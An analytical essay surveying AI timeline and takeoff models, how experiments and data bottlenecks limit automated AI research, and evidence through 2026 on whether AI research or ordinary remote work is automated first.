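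The model also allows for AI that gets better at improving algorithms without getting better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms "narrow" and the ability to do economically valuable work "broad". Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research. Tom Reed argues that if other work requires data that companies don't have, AI research could accelerate while that work does not. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow ability is more likely than broad ability to accelerate in the near term, though they, like Davidson, allow that an AI with narrow ability might discover a more sample-efficient way to learn.

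AI might not improve every part of its own design. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts of progress where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster.

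Revenue could relieve some of these shortages, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for the data and chips that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of the model but leave it out of their numerical test, partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. None of their versions includes physical experiments.

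*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiments and finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of its simulations. An explosion requires returns above 1 both for AI taking over research tasks and for AI becoming cheaper to run. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for becoming cheaper to run. If scarce experiments reduced the 1.07 by a further 10%, it would fall to 0.96, and the central estimates would no longer produce an explosion. The 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if experiments do not limit progress.

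### Economic models with a physical sector

Economists have been more willing to include the physical world, though usually to study wages and growth rather than research. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work they must do in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. By this definition, running a laboratory bench experiment would be physical too.

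Kording and Marinescu combine the two sectors with the constant-elasticity formula. They set the elasticity below 1, so once AI is abundant, more of it adds almost nothing unless the physical sector grows. They call this intelligence saturation. Their model counts data as part of AI capital, along with hardware and software, so data grow as fast as AI does.

The saturation follows from the elasticity that Kording and Marinescu take from the same research on US manufacturing that others have applied to AI research. When they make the sectors easy to substitute for each other, output can grow without limit. They say that some of their other parameters are only illustrative, and they offer an online tool for changing them.

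They also cite evidence that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. For example, research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year across the fields one study examined. But productivity could fall because ideas get harder to find, even if equipment and experiments are plentiful, so the decline is weak evidence about how much a fixed physical sector would limit AI.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives dates for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do easily, such as picking up a cup, often require far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Pascual Restrepo had modelled an economy in which AI can do any human task with enough computing power. Bara adds physical tasks that need much more computing power than other tasks.

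In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of thinking, and the world's computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the thinking after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These dates depend on both assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, AI could do all the physical work after about 15 years. The computing requirements Bara cites are also consistent with physical work taking only a hundred times as much computation as thinking. With both changes, AI could do all the physical work after about six years.

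Bara's main theoretical result, that people permanently keep a share of income, depends on similar choices. It requires either a limit on the world's computing power or some essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. The model also assumes that machines need only computing power to do physical work, so no robots have to be built. The model shows how a physical bottleneck could preserve human jobs, but it is not evidence about when laboratories will automate.

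Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* comes closer to that question by considering chip research, robotics and biomedical research separately. It describes the number of experiments researchers can run as the most likely limit in general, although the obstacles differ between fields.

The table compares the models. A dash means that the model gives no date.

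| Model | Computing experiments | Physical experiments | Real-world data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | No | No | Only through the length of feedback | AGI in 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Yes | Only within hardware research | No | AGI in 2040 with the original settings |
| *GATE* | Within software research | Only within hardware research | No | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Yes | No | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms | Automated Coder in late 2030, with Lifland's settings |
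| METR's eight-parameter model | Within total computing power | No | No | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but without a measured value | – |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | No | No | No | – |
| Kording and Marinescu | No | Only within the physical sector | Within AI capital | – |
| Bara | No | Only within physical tasks | No | 11.5 years for thinking, 92 for physical work |

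### What past trends already include

A model can leave out experiments and data collection and still give the right date. AI companies had to run experiments and collect data throughout the years that forecasters' trends cover. If AI's time horizon doubled every few months despite those delays, extending the trend assumes similar delays in future, and a forecaster who adds extra time for them counts them twice. These delays change the forecast only if they grow or shrink.

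Halstead makes this argument about a different obstacle, the difficulty of trusting AI's work. He points out that this difficulty has already reduced how much AI helps engineers, so the trend in coding uplift should reflect it. But he adds that the trend could still slow if AI's technical skill improves faster than its trustworthiness. The same reasoning applies to data and experiments.

A bottleneck can also become more limiting without getting slower. Suppose experiments take a quarter of a team's time and thinking takes the rest. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the team works about three times as fast, and experiments now take 77% of its time. Making the thinking ten times faster again speeds up the team by only 26%, whereas someone extrapolating from the first gain would have expected its speed to triple again.

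This is a weakness of the November forecasts. METR's estimate describes Anthropic's progress as a whole, so the 1.7-fold speed-up already includes the time the company spends waiting for experiments and data. It doesn't show how much longer the waits would be, relative to the time spent thinking, at a 5-fold or 10-fold speed-up. To estimate that, the forecasters need to model both experiments and data explicitly. The AI Futures Model includes experiments but not data.

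A slowdown in the supply of chips would also tighten the limit. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would reduce the pace before counting any help from AI. Slower growth in compute would leave companies with less for both training and the experiments that produce better algorithms.

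Past trends have also broken upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models learn partly by practising on problems with checkable answers, so the acceleration may have happened because companies found a way around the limited supply of useful human text. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend, including its data shortage, would have underestimated progress.

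*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI exceeded the projections Todd made in 2025 by extending existing trends to the end of 2026. This is evidence against assuming that a new bottleneck is about to stop progress in software and mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about fields where AI has to wait for laboratory results.

Some gains may be possible only once. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50%, but it cannot raise it fiftyfold again. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

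A trend includes only the delays in the work it measures. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so their trend reflects the time needed to run computing experiments and collect data on code. It includes no clinical trials, so extending it cannot show when AI will develop drugs quickly. Extending the past rate of drug approvals would account for the trials but not for AI doing more of the thinking, because AI did little of it in the years that rate covers.

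The tasks are also getting longer. In the same November report, METR found that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continues for a year, that becomes about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An AI can still practice software tasks of that length quickly, but if the task is to grow cells for seven weeks, each attempt takes the AI seven weeks too. Cotra's horizon length would then be time the AI has to wait, and the past trend would include little of that waiting.

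## Whether research is automated before or after other work

If research depends heavily on experiments and on data nobody has collected, AI should take over most ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers. But AI research should be one of the first jobs AI takes over if it needs little beyond code and chips. Forecasters have published both predictions, and events since early 2025 allow a first comparison of the two.

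### Ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett predicted in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI that AI would automate ordinary jobs before research. They judged that most research tasks require skills beyond abstract reasoning, such as using equipment, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a long project on course. An AI with all these skills could also do the work of most shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff. They therefore expect several waves of job losses before AI greatly speeds up progress in medicine or technology.

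They also argue that there is more money in automating ordinary work than in automating research. By their estimate, research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, out of a total of 1.9. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. These figures suggest that AI companies will find most of their customers outside research. They are weaker evidence about which jobs AI will be able to do first. An AI company can also automate its own research without having any customers for it.

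Even when AI can do research, Erdil and Barnett expect science to speed up mainly because a bigger economy can supply what researchers need. *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of the MRI scanner, which no amount of medical research could have produced in 1925. It needed liquid helium plants, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, which other industries developed for other purposes. Some future treatments may also depend on new industries. But rentosertib, the lung drug, is an ordinary small molecule that existing factories can make, and its developers have mainly had to wait for results from patients.

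### Erdil's twenty years

In April 2025, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Erdil estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumes that AI will have automated their jobs when the AI industry's revenue reaches that level. If the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

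A second calculation, based on computing power, gives a similar date. Erdil assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years AI will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. The calculation relies on a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does.

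Neither calculation has a term for experiments or data. Erdil cites both in arguing that AI is unlikely to speed up its own development enough to automate remote work far sooner. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubles. His reasons are that data and experiment compute would run short, that the researcher's job is harder than it looks, and that many software improvements work only at large scale. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and thinks such an acceleration would be about as likely as not if they failed.

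Erdil had already shortened his forecast for AI that could do any job that can be done remotely. In November 2023 he said it would take 40 years, but in a March 2025 podcast with Barnett about why their timelines differed, he said about 30. He explained that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and about revenue, having expected leading AI companies to take around ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year.

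Revenue has since grown even faster. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026. Erdil considers revenue a better guide than test scores, so this growth should make his forecast earlier, but he doesn't seem to have published a new one. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows 15 forecasts, including Erdil's, and reports that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

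### AI research first

Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI may well automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain an advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete AI research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

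Critics of Erdil and Barnett have given other reasons why research might be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could pay even if the AI were expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. And few laws require humans to do the research.

Both sides could be partly right, since Erdil and Barnett's main example was a medical scientist and Chan and colleagues are writing about AI software. AI might take over AI research first, then office work, then laboratory science. The two sides directly disagree about the first two, because Erdil doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

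He defended this view in an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. Tests of AI research have to be compact and easy to score, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of it. A person who could do that would probably make a good researcher, but an AI might do it and still be unable to work from vague instructions in a very large codebase.

Patel replied with a survey in which AI researchers guessed that they would make about a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. The constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights for thinking and computing, gives only a tenth, so the researchers seem to think computing matters less than Erdil does. Erdil answered that nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry loses that much computing power. A single researcher with few chips can still use discoveries that others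 make with more.

Erdil also doubted reports that AI was already saving researchers a lot of time. That doubt now looks mistaken, at least for Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress there was about twice as fast as before.

A month after the interview, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code, but that engineers would remain in demand for planning features, testing and coordinating teams. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and the profession grew anyway. Software engineering could therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate, but one of the last that it automates fully.

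### What happened inside Anthropic

The most detailed public figures on AI research come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It passed 90% in September, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing.

Anthropic also tries to measure how much of the rest of its research is automated. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026,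 up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

Anthropic's own model produced the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for rating errors to explain, unless the rating standard also changed. The rise supports Chan and colleagues' claim that the automation of AI research would start early.

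Research did not speed up in proportion. In August, when Claude was already writing most of the code, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe its pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later judged that this understated the acceleration, but its own estimate was only about double. This fits Erdil's view that coding is only one part of the job and that other parts limit the pace.

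### What happened to ordinary work

AI has also become much better at ordinary remote work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% a little over a year later.

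This 41.3% isn't comparable with the 26% for research, so the two figures don't show that freelance work is further along. The index measures what an AI can do in a test, while Anthropic's figure measures how staff use it. Freelance projects also come with a client's brief, whereas much of an office job is finding out what needs doing. But the rise counts against the idea that automation is advancing quickly in AI research and not at all in other computer work. Erdil and Barnett were right that the skills for the two would be hard to separate, though AI is improving at both much faster than Erdil's 20-year median suggests.

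Businesses have been slower to use these abilities. According to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that people still used Claude mostly for a few tasks, many related to coding. Even researchers outside AI companies were slow to change. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

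Routine work shows some signs of displacement. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Wright (2026) reports in *Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* that Amazon decided to close Mechanical Turk to new users from July 30. The service pays people for small online tasks such as transcribing audio. These changes are small compared with the disruptive waves that Erdil and Barnett expected.

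Their prediction could still come true, because they said only that the waves would arrive before AI transformed science or the economy, and AI has transformed neither yet. But AI researchers began using AI heavily before it had spread through the rest of the economy.

Laboratory science fits their account better. Robots still depend on people to prepare materials and fix faults, and AI-designed drugs still have to pass human trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo disputes Dario Amodei's suggestion that better drugs could cut trials to about a year, and argues that a lack of intelligence rarely holds progress back. But the delays in medicine show only that laboratory science is automated later than AI research, not that ordinary jobs must be automated before research.

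### Assistance and full automation

All the evidence so far concerns partial automation, while both predictions are about full automation. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes that AI has fully automated AI research if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra points out that in every major sector of the economy, output would still fall to zero if nobody could work in it. A farm has many more machines than it did a thousand years ago, but they would all stand idle without people.

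By this standard, neither research nor ordinary work had been automated when Cotra wrote in April 2026, so either could still be automated first, even if AI is further along in the other. For example, if AI does 90% of a researcher's tasks and 40% of an office manager's, automating the researcher's last 10% could still take longer than automating the manager's remaining 60%.

Part of the work left to people is deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

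Claude is getting better at the first kind of decision too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But a person had created the situation at each step, and choosing one step well doesn't guarantee that a project of a hundred steps will turn out well.

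Reliability is another obstacle. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that AI always completes about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If a job consists of ten such tasks and they are independent, the chance that it includes none that AI never completes is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. AI could therefore save workers in such jobs a lot of time but almost never be able to replace them.

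In Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, a researcher tested AI on pieces of his own job. He asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive website for a complex economic model. The site worked, but it had missing parts and so many factual errors that he couldn't use it. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. The task needed no laboratory, and much of the difficulty was getting every detail right.

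### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics is the field of research where AI has advanced furthest. In his April 2025 interview, Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proving a theorem is different from inventing a concept, but progress on this scale makes Erdil's remark look badly out of date.

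This seems to support the view that AI advances fastest where research needs no experiments, but mathematical answers are also unusually easy to verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and such automatic checks are also well suited to reinforcement learning. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that another of the year's results was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

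Mathematics alone can't separate these explanations, because it has both advantages. Other fields have only one of them.

| Work | Needs physical experiments | Quick, clear check | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | No | Yes | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| Well-specified software | No | Yes | AI completes tasks of up to 27 skilled hours half the time |
| Open-ended AI research papers | No | No | Expert reviewers rejected both papers by AI agents |
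| Designing proteins that bind a target | Yes | Fairly | About one new design in nine binds |
| Drugs that help patients | Yes | No | No full FDA approval by October 2026 |

The third row is the most informative. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run all their experiments on computers, but no program could determine whether an idea was worth another week of work.

Wiblin says METR and many others have observed that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is how much feedback it gets on whether it is succeeding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds a similar divide within software engineering (SWE). Its author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of the tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. The same author gave slightly less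 than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Laboratories do not explain the gap between these two forecasts, though METR's 27-hour figure suggests that the first was too high, at least for METR's own tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu have a different explanation, based on Moravec's paradox. People have had little time to evolve an aptitude for mathematics or chess, so the human standard is low. In the podcast with Barnett, Erdil estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times more effective computing power to go from the level of a club chess player to that of a world champion. The gap between people would not be so wide in a skill that evolution had refined, such as running. The explanation correctly predicts that mathematics would be easier for AI than handling objects. It explains less well why some kinds of desk research are harder for AI than others,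 since people didn't evolve to do any of them.

Wiblin notes that AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because better coding helps to automate AI research. This effort may partly explain why AI is further ahead in software than in other work, though companies also chose coding partly because its results are easy to check.

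How easily work can be verified explains more of the table than whether it requires experiments, but the two overlap. Clinical trials verify that a drug works, and they are slow because the body takes time to respond. An assay that tests whether a protein binds is also a physical experiment, but it gives a clear result within days, and a laboratory can run hundreds at once. AI might therefore learn to design binding proteins reliably before it learns to run a shop, where the owner may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right.
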